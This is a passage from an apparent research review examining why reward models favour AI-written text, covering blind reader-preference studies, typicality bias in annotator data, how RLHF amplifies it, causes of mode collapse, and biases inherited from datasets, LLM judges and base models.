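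The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. In some trials they picked the excerpt they thought was better written, and in others the one they thought was closer to the author's style. The judges didn't know who had written which text, and the writers never judged their own work. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, training each copy further on one living author's complete works. The two conditions produced 10,920 choices.

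The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI text with probability $p$, they choose the human text with probability $1-p$. The reported ratio compares the AI text's odds of winning with the human text's:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

For MFA readers' judgements of ordinary AI text, the ratio was 0.13. This means that they chose the human text about 73% of the time, or slightly less than three times as often as the AI text, not nearly eight times as often as the ratio might suggest. The table converts all the ratios in this way, and the converted figures for the fine-tuned models match the probabilities that the paper gives.

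| Readers and question | Chose ordinary AI text | Chose fine-tuned AI text |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| MFA readers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

General readers and MFA readers disagreed about which ordinary texts were better written. Both groups judged the same pairs, so differences between the texts cannot explain the disagreement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that could detect only whether a text was AI-written would learn to score AI text 0.3 points higher than human text if trained on the general readers' choices, and 1.0 point lower if trained on the MFA readers' choices.

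General readers also agreed little with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two general readers given the same pair therefore chose the same text only about 55% of the time, compared with more than 70% for MFA readers. The 57% majority is an average over people who either had very different tastes or found it hard to choose.

Fine-tuning reversed the MFA readers' preference, but the AI text that both groups preferred was the text that least resembled typical AI writing. A commercial detector identified 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The reversal therefore does not mean that the MFA readers came to like the usual style of AI models. This result rests on one excerpt from each of 30 fine-tuned models, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice.

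A *New York Times* quiz provided a much larger but less controlled comparison. In each of five pairs, readers chose between a short passage by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by a well-known writer. According to the forum essay *Problems with AI prose*, 65% of readers preferred Claude's science writing to Carl Sagan's. They chose Claude 50% of the time against Cormac McCarthy, 49% against Ursula K. Le Guin, 48% against the poet Elizabeth Bishop and 44% against Hilary Mantel. These shares average 51%. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an overall figure of 54% from more than 86,000 readers, which may reflect a different date or way of counting.

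Chance variation is negligible with so many readers, but the design favoured Claude in some ways. Each passage was only a few sentences long, and Claude could see the human passage when writing its own. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post, points out that Claude had also chosen the human passages, and not all of them were especially good. On the other hand, some readers probably recognised a famous passage. The near-even results suggest that many general readers have no strong preference between passages this short.

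Older studies show a wider range of results. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, collected individual ratings from several experiments and calculated how often readers favoured the AI texts.

| Readers | Texts | Human writers | AI writer | Readers favoured AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | 122 film synopses | Average writers | BART-large, a small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
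| 10 literature students | 65 stories | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | 180 film synopses | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | 48 stories | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The experts did not know who had written the texts, whereas the business students were told different things about authorship. These figures can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the more expert readers also judged stronger human writing. The MFA experiment avoids this problem, and the gap between its readers was smaller. The business students' preference is also poor evidence that they like the style of aligned models, since BART-large is much older than today's chatbots.

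Marco and colleagues also modelled each reader's choices from 17 measurable features of the texts. Non-experts' choices depended more on sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability, while experts' depended more on the variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone. These are correlations, but they may explain why the same story might please one group and disappoint the other.

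### Advice and other practical writing

Expert readers do not always prefer human text. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated 104 pairs of answers to questions from a newspaper advice column. The column's expert wrote one answer in each pair and an AI wrote the other, and the clinicians did not know which was which. The AI answers averaged 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.05 for the expert's. They also scored slightly higher for scientific quality, but that difference could be due to chance.

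Other readers showed a similar preference. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants in four experiments, with 54 to 247 people each, preferred AI replies to human ones. The researchers told only some participants who had written the replies. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* compared AI-written titles with the published titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals. Twenty-one raters made 1,049 choices and picked the AI title 61.8% of the time.

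Human readers do not always prefer AI text. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, participants rated human-written messages about weight loss as slightly more helpful than AI ones, by 0.15 standard deviations. They did not know who had written each message, and mistook half of the AI messages for human ones. Laurito and colleagues' research assistants also mostly preferred human-written product descriptions. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of style, because the AI and human texts also differed in content.

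### When readers know or suspect that a machine wrote the text

People usually think less of creative writing when they believe an AI wrote it. In the largest test, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*), Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who mostly read poems and stories by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

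*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports many attempts to remove the penalty. The researchers varied the genre and tone, gave the AI a name and a gender, and had participants read about its abilities, but none of these changes reliably helped. Describing the AI as a tool used by a human writer didn't help either, even when the text was really an award-winning human story. The best explanation they found was that readers saw AI writing as less authentic.

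The researchers measured this penalty by comparing ratings of the same text under different labels, so it isn't evidence about style. Testing a preference for style requires showing readers different texts while keeping their belief about the author the same. Porter and Machery's poetry experiment measured both effects. Readers rated the AI poems about 1.0 point higher than the human poems, but those who believed that all the poems were by an AI gave ratings about 0.8 points lower than those who believed that all were by people. Someone can therefore like AI text and still dislike the idea of an AI author. A reward model normally scores only the text and its prompt, so an author's name cannot cause a gap in its scores.

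The penalty may also affect what people say more than what they do. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, showed 654 participants a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-written. Those who saw the AI label rated the content lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

Readers still guess who wrote a text when its author is hidden. In the poetry experiment, the 230 readers without labels rated each poem and then said whether they thought a person had written it. Chen and colleagues found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it, even after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. The experiment can't show whether readers took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author or enjoyed poems more when they suspected one.

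A study of haiku found a similar pattern. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) showed 144 Japanese university students haiku by six language models and by people who had entered online contests. The students' ratings depended more on who they thought wrote a haiku than on who actually wrote it. They could not reliably distinguish haiku by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 from human ones.

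Readers' guesses about whether an AI wrote a text also complicate the split between general and literary readers. The MFA readers were less likely to choose a text that the AI detector scored as more machine-like, while general readers showed little such tendency. The MFA readers may have disliked the features typical of AI writing, or they may have recognised the text as AI-written and marked it down for that reason. The frequency of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's scores and the MFA readers' choices, and the three features the researchers measured accounted for only 25% in total. Telling readers that an AI had written both texts would help to separate a dislike of the style from a dislike of its source.

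### Does a single choice express a preference?

All these comparisons assume that a reader's answer reflects a preference the reader already had. Survey researchers have long doubted this. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political question at different times, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may also form a preference on the spot, based on whatever they notice.

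Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain both kinds of answer. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

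Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. But they had selected these cases because the scores differed, so the figures don't measure how common such answers are among all ratings. Rating one response on a 100-point scale may also be harder than choosing between two. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

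*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people make the same choice twice. Ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response both times in 51 pairs, or 68%. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called one slightly better.

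To see what 68% means, suppose that each person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $q$ each time, with no ties. Two choices agree if the person picks the usual favourite both times or the other response both times:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.8.$$

On this model, a single choice matches the person's usual preference about 80% of the time. These random changes make a real majority look smaller, but they cannot create one where none exists. If 60% of people usually preferred the AI text, only 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% would choose it on a given occasion. The true majorities among general readers could therefore be somewhat larger than the modest ones observed. The 80% is a rough estimate, since it comes from ten people comparing one AI response with another.

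Different people's stable preferences can also conflict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair of responses. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand and sorted their causes into ten categories. A single disagreement could have several causes.

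| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The other categories were technical complexity and four kinds of disagreement about refusals. Most disagreements had sensible causes and were not simply mistakes. Length and formatting were common causes, and many reward models also consistently favour or penalise these features.

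Reward models often fail to reflect this division. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a Skywork reward model gave its preferred response a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. A large score difference is therefore weak evidence that people agree.

### Preferences by genre and kind of reader

None of the large blind experiments tested general readers on amateur stories, where the score gap is widest. General readers slightly preferred ordinary AI prose to excerpts by trained writers, so they would probably prefer it to most amateur stories by a wider margin. If so, part of the gap reflects general readers' taste. Readers with literary training would be less likely to share that taste, although even they might choose competent AI prose over a weak amateur story.

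For literary fiction, a reward model cannot match both experts and general readers. A Skywork model's strong preference for paragraphs by award-winning authors is similar to the experts' choices, while a model that favours ordinary AI prose is closer to general readers. For poetry, the evidence of a preference for AI text comes from people who seldom read poems, and the near-even vote on Bishop's poem suggests that this preference does not extend to every audience or poem.

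Readers prefer AI text more consistently when it gives advice, and clinicians shared this preference, but better content could explain it just as well as style could. For product descriptions, the limited evidence from human readers suggests that they prefer human-written text. Some reward models score news articles and customer reviews very differently depending on whether a human or an AI wrote them, but there is still no comparable blind test of these genres with human readers.

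## Do annotators favour familiar text, and what does training make of that?

When annotators rate two AI responses as equally correct, they tend to rate the more predictable one as more helpful. If preference data contain this bias, training can make text that was already likely under the base model even more likely. Reward models trained on such data may also favour AI text because it is more predictable than human writing. But the measured preference is moderate, some of it may be a preference for clearer writing, and the main test compared AI responses only with one another.

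### The typicality-bias hypothesis

Aligned models often give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a request, a loss of variety known as mode collapse. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke five times. Researchers had mostly blamed the training algorithm. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cause in the preference data, which it calls typicality bias. Annotators, it argues, systematically favour text that feels familiar.

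The idea that annotators favour familiar text comes from older research in psychology. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after meeting them repeatedly. Work on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, suggests that people judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. People also tend to accept information less critically when it fits their expectations. This research was not about chatbot responses, so it makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't establish it.

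Zhang and colleagues express the hypothesis as an equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, and $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its log-likelihood under a base model, which measures typicality. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much typicality counts. The noise term $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

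### The test on equally correct responses

Estimating $\alpha$ requires responses that differ in typicality but not in usefulness. Zhang and colleagues used the *HelpSteer* dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at NVIDIA. About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each response separately instead of choosing between two.

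Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and counted the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner. They then computed each response's average log-likelihood per token, $\bar{\ell}$, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\bar{\ell}_1 - \bar{\ell}_2)\big).$$

They repeated this with two base models. They also analysed 28,283 pairs, including ones whose responses differed in correctness, and adjusted for that difference. The table's last column converts the paper's odds ratios into the chance that the more typical response wins when both responses are equally correct and its advantage in log-likelihood is one standard deviation.

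| Pairs | Base model | Estimate of α | Chance that the more typical response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 59% |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 64% |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 65% |

The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so chance cannot explain the results. In the matched pairs, one standard deviation is about 0.6 nats per token. The paper describes the effect there as a rise of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that compares a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival with one that is one standard deviation less typical. Compared with an even split, being one standard deviation more typical raises a response's chance of being preferred by about 9 points.

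The effect across all equally correct pairs is probably smaller still. HelpSteer contains roughly 50,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the 28,283 in the larger analysis probably leave out ties, where both responses got the same helpfulness rating. If so, the 59% applies only when annotators rated one response as more helpful than the other.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a simpler check on four other datasets. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often a base model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They used five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

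| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Base model favoured the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | People | 51.6% to 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% |
| Skywork | People and AI models | 58.8% to 61.7% |

These results are weaker evidence for a bias, because the researchers did not match the responses on correctness. Annotators may have chosen better responses that happened to be more predictable. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgements, so it can't show what human annotators favour. The effect was weakest for the Reddit summaries, which people had judged. With 2,500 pairs, chance variation is about 2 percentage points either way, so the lowest figure, 51.6%, is compatible with no preference.

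### Familiarity or quality?

The estimate of $\alpha$ measures a bias only if the matched responses were equally useful, and equal correctness does not guarantee that. Wang and colleagues defined correctness as including all the relevant facts without errors, so a correct response can still be confusing or ignore the tone the user asked for. Correctness was also rated on only five levels, so two responses that both got a 3 may differ in accuracy.

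Likelihood may also measure clarity. Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, measured coherence using perplexity under a base model, a transformation of the average log-likelihood per token. In a standard test of this use, their model, Llama 2 13B, distinguished intact texts from shuffled versions with over 98% accuracy on the two collections they report. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat nearly the same quantity as a measure of typicality.

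The difference matters most for responses with very low likelihood. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research which found that generated text is worse at both ends of the likelihood range. Very unlikely text is often garbled, so annotators who avoid it may be choosing the better response, and so may LLM judges. The HelpSteer pairs also suggest that likelihood is related to quality. Differences in likelihood vary about twice as much across all the pairs as across those with equal correctness, so responses that differ in correctness seem to differ more in likelihood.

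However, HelpSteer's statistics weaken the objection about clarity. Correctness has a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, so it accounts for about 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%, so coherence ratings add almost nothing on average once correctness is known. If predictable responses won because they were clearer, the coherence ratings must have missed most of that clarity. These are averages over the whole dataset, and coherence could matter more in the matched pairs. Adding coherence to the fit would test this.

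Length is another possible cause. The first few words of a text are the hardest to predict, so short texts tend to have a lower average likelihood. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without their prompts, a one-word story, "Silence", came out at 6.2 nats per token, about three times the average for ordinary stories. Including the prompt reduces the problem, but short responses may still look somewhat less typical. Annotators also gave slightly higher helpfulness ratings to more verbose responses (a correlation of 0.26), so some of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for longer text.

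The test could also underestimate the bias. If text that is easier to process seems truer, as the psychological research suggests, annotators would rate typical responses higher for correctness as well as helpfulness. Comparing only responses with equal correctness ratings would then remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

The size of the bias may depend on the annotators and their instructions. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94. Correctness therefore leaves about 11% of the variation in helpfulness unexplained, compared with 27% in HelpSteer, so any typicality bias separate from correctness has less room to affect the ratings.

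### From AI responses to human writing

All the responses in HelpSteer came from a single NVIDIA language model with 43 billion parameters. When two responses by the same model differ in likelihood, the less likely one may contain an odd word choice or a sentence that went wrong, which annotators could dislike. Human writing may be less predictable for reasons that annotators could enjoy, such as a distinctive voice or details from personal experience.

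If the bias did carry over unchanged, with $\alpha = 0.57$, people would choose an AI text that is one nat per token more predictable than an equally good human text about 64% of the time. General readers in the fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues chose ordinary AI prose a little less often, 57% of the time. But the trained writers chose the human text 73% of the time, so if they had a typicality bias too, other qualities of the human writing outweighed it.

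The hypothesis would therefore predict a score gap between AI and human text, but the HelpSteer test doesn't establish that typicality causes the gap. The test also measured annotators' ratings, not the scores of a reward model trained on them. The closest evidence from reward models is Christian and colleagues' finding that many of them favour common words, though this preference depended on the prompt.

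### How training amplifies the bias

Zhang and colleagues' next step is mathematical. They substitute their reward equation into the closed-form solution for RLHF, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\beta}\; e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}.$$

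The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to" and stands in for the rescaling factor $1/Z(x)$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each term in the reward becomes a separate factor. The typicality term becomes a power of the base model's probability:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

The solution already contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ once, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. The noise factor $e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves

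$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, the exponent $\gamma$ is 1, and equally useful responses keep their relative probabilities from the base model. If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, which makes likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

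Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally useful, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\gamma = 2$, the ideal policy squares these to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum, 0.52, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31.

| Exponent γ | Relation between α and β | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α = 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | α = β | 0.69 | 0.31 |
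| 5 | α = 4β | 0.88 | 0.12 |

As $\gamma$ grows, the policy gets closer to always giving the first answer. Typicality breaks ties, so it matters most for requests with many equally good answers, such as jokes or stories. A weaker KL penalty strengthens the effect, because a smaller $\beta$ makes $\alpha/\beta$ larger. The derivation also assumes that RLHF starts from the base model used to measure typicality, but developers usually start from a model that has already been trained by imitation.

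### Single tokens and whole responses

There is a mismatch between the test and the derivation. The derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, while the estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 come from averages per token. For responses of $T$ tokens, a weight of $\alpha$ on the average equals a weight of $\alpha/T$ on the sum, so the exponent implied by the data is

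$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{T\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7 for one-token answers but only 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens. In the example above, training would raise the first answer's probability from 60% to 94% if both answers were one token long, but only to 60.6% if both were 100 tokens long. The measured values of $\alpha$ therefore don't support the formula $1 + \alpha/\beta$ for responses of ordinary length.

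The bias could still affect long responses through their style. Two styles of writing can differ a lot in predictability per token, even though two particular long answers with total probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 hardly differ. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are in a plain style and half are in an unusual but equally useful one. If the plain responses are 0.6 nats per token more predictable, roughly one standard deviation in the matched HelpSteer pairs, their reward is 0.34 points higher. The ideal policy would then use the plain style 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 58% of the time with $\beta = 1$.

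If the penalty is weak, a per-token bias of the measured size could thus push a model strongly towards a predictable style without making it repeat one exact answer. This would happen only if the reward model learned the full bias from its preference data.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to get more variety from a finished model, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a model that favours the most typical response will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but will answer a request for a distribution with a varied set.

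They measured diversity by how much responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They also asked questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", and measured what share of the correct answers appeared. The table gives averages over the models they tested.

| Task | One response per request | A list of several | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
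| Poems (diversity) | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories (diversity) | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes (diversity) | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Questions with many answers (coverage) | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list. A plain list achieved 59% of the improvement over single requests for stories, 66% for poems, 89% for jokes and 95% for coverage. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, whatever made it repetitive. The probabilities had a clearer benefit in human ratings of story variety, which were 3.06 out of 4 with probabilities, 2.76 for plain lists and 2.74 for single requests. These ratings came from only 90 pairs of stories across the three methods.

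*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test on simple questions with many answers, found little advantage in asking for probabilities as well as a list of all possible answers. With GPT-4o, a plain request for the list covered 92.8% of the possible answers within 100 responses, and adding probabilities lowered this to 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%. Zhang and colleagues' original prompt covered fewer answers with both models, 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama.

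With verbalized sampling, aligned models can still produce much of the variety that they normally don't. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. With single requests, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training, but verbalized sampling kept it at about 15%. They also compared the probabilities that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states with how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text. The models' probabilities matched these frequencies much better than equal probabilities would have, which suggests that the models had kept some information about what is common.

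These results fit the typicality account, but they would also fit any other cause of mode collapse that leaves the base model's knowledge intact, so they provide little evidence about whether annotators' preference for familiar text is the cause.

### Other causes of lost diversity

Some researchers think RLHF would reduce diversity even if annotators had no typicality bias. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty carries the starting model's biases into the trained model, even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model already gives A 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives A 93% of the time. With smaller values of $\beta$, the minority's choice can almost vanish, which Xiao and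 colleagues call preference collapse.

This penalty also favours the starting model's likely answers. But when two answers are equally useful, the penalty alone leaves a 60–40 split between them unchanged, whereas typicality bias widens it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising the average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure towards a single answer. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) argues that the usual training method can also lose variety that the ideal policy would keep. When $\beta$ is small, the reward dominates each update and concentrates the policy on a few successful responses. Real training may therefore narrow a model's output more than the closed-form solution implies.

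Much of the loss of diversity can also happen before preference training starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers published several versions trained from the same base model. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

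| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Imitation involves no choices between responses, so typicality bias in preference data cannot directly explain the largest losses of diversity. It might contribute indirectly, because the examples came from other aligned models. The Think version imitated only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mix. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data strongly influence when diversity falls. But the versions differed in several ways, and Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect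 of the data. The large losses during imitation are consistent with Nik Khah and Bahreini's result for OLMo-2 and Zephyr, where nearly all the increase in predictability came from that stage.

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on programming problems, so most of it came from the models making fewer mistakes. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% remained. For stories, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of the base model's diversity, but an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all their diversity, and the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

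Fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided how often two of a model's answers match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means it has too much. For example, if people split evenly between two survey answers, two randomly chosen people agree 50% of the time. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.64.

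The researchers trained four small aligned models to imitate people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started closest to the human level, but training on a small number of answers made it too uniform, and its ratio reached 2.2 on one survey. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two models started with too much variety and two with too little, and training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

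Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model's repetition rate differs from the human rate by at most the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as they do. The result does not carry over to preference training when annotators favour typical text, because the model is then trained to satisfy that bias, and more preference data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

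## How much of the gap comes from the training data and the optimisation?

A reward model can score AI text above human writing even if none of its annotators prefers AI text. Most preference datasets contain little or no human writing, RLHF selects for text that scores highly, and aligned models pick up a shared style by imitating examples. No experiment seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes to the score gap. But arithmetic shows that optimisation could turn mild preferences into a large gap, and experiments show that the preference data and the language model used to build a reward model also affect its scores.

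### Who writes and judges the responses

Language models wrote the responses in most of the preference datasets used to train chatbots, and in some datasets they also judged them. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two such datasets. The Tulu mixture has about 270,000 pairs of responses from many language models, and GPT-4o judged them. The Skywork mixture has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) used two other datasets. One is unusual because people wrote all the answers, which came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

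| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | OpenAI's language models | Contractors |
| HelpSteer | One NVIDIA language model | About 200 annotators |
| PRISM | 21 language models | The people chatting with them |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | GPT-4 |
| Tulu mixture | Language models | GPT-4o |
| AlpacaFarm | Language models | Language models imitating human judges |
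| Stack Exchange | People | Users of the site, by voting |

If every comparison is between two AI responses, the data leave the score of human writing open. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if a person wrote $y$ and 0 if a language model did, and add a bonus $c$ to the score of all human writing. For every pair in the data, both values of $h$ are 0, so

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c\,h(y_1)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c\,h(y_2)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

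The loss is the same whether $c$ is +5 or −5, so these comparisons cannot determine whether human writing should score above or below AI writing.

A reward model scores human writing by the features that separated chosen AI responses from rejected ones. If it has learned to add 0.64 points for a list, it will score a human answer without a list 0.64 points below an otherwise equal AI answer with one, even though no annotator compared the two. Human writing may share some features with rejected AI responses, such as spelling mistakes, and others with chosen ones, such as specific detail. The reward model could therefore favour either human or AI writing, depending on the genre and the model. The GRM models' results fit this explanation, with AI text scoring higher in creative writing and human text scoring higher in reviews.

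### When an AI model labels the pairs

LLM judges generally prefer AI text to human writing, but this has no direct effect on pairs in which both responses are AI-written. The judges can still favour one response because of features that differ between the two. An AI judge may also apply a preference more consistently than people do. If 60% of people prefer the response with a list, the ideal score difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If an AI judge chooses that response 90% of the time, the difference rises to $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, even though the judge agrees with the majority.

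A judge might also favour models related to it. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that, after adjusting for response quality, GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A reward model trained on a GPT judge's labels could therefore learn a preference for GPT's style, if the pairs include GPT's responses. Żatuchin, however, found almost no extra preference for a judge's own text among five older models. He also cites research in which models favoured their own passages when prompts concerned style but not facts. AI labelling probably passes on preferences that many models share more than a preference for one particular model.

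### Preferences inherited from a language model

Developers build reward models from existing language models, so a reward model may start with preferences that no annotator gave it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built from Llama or Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts about the best or worst things. Some words concerned agency, such as "success" and "skills", and others concerned communion, such as "love" and "friends".

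In rankings of the best things, Llama-based reward models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The pattern reversed in rankings of the worst things. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before they were made into reward models, including in the base versions.

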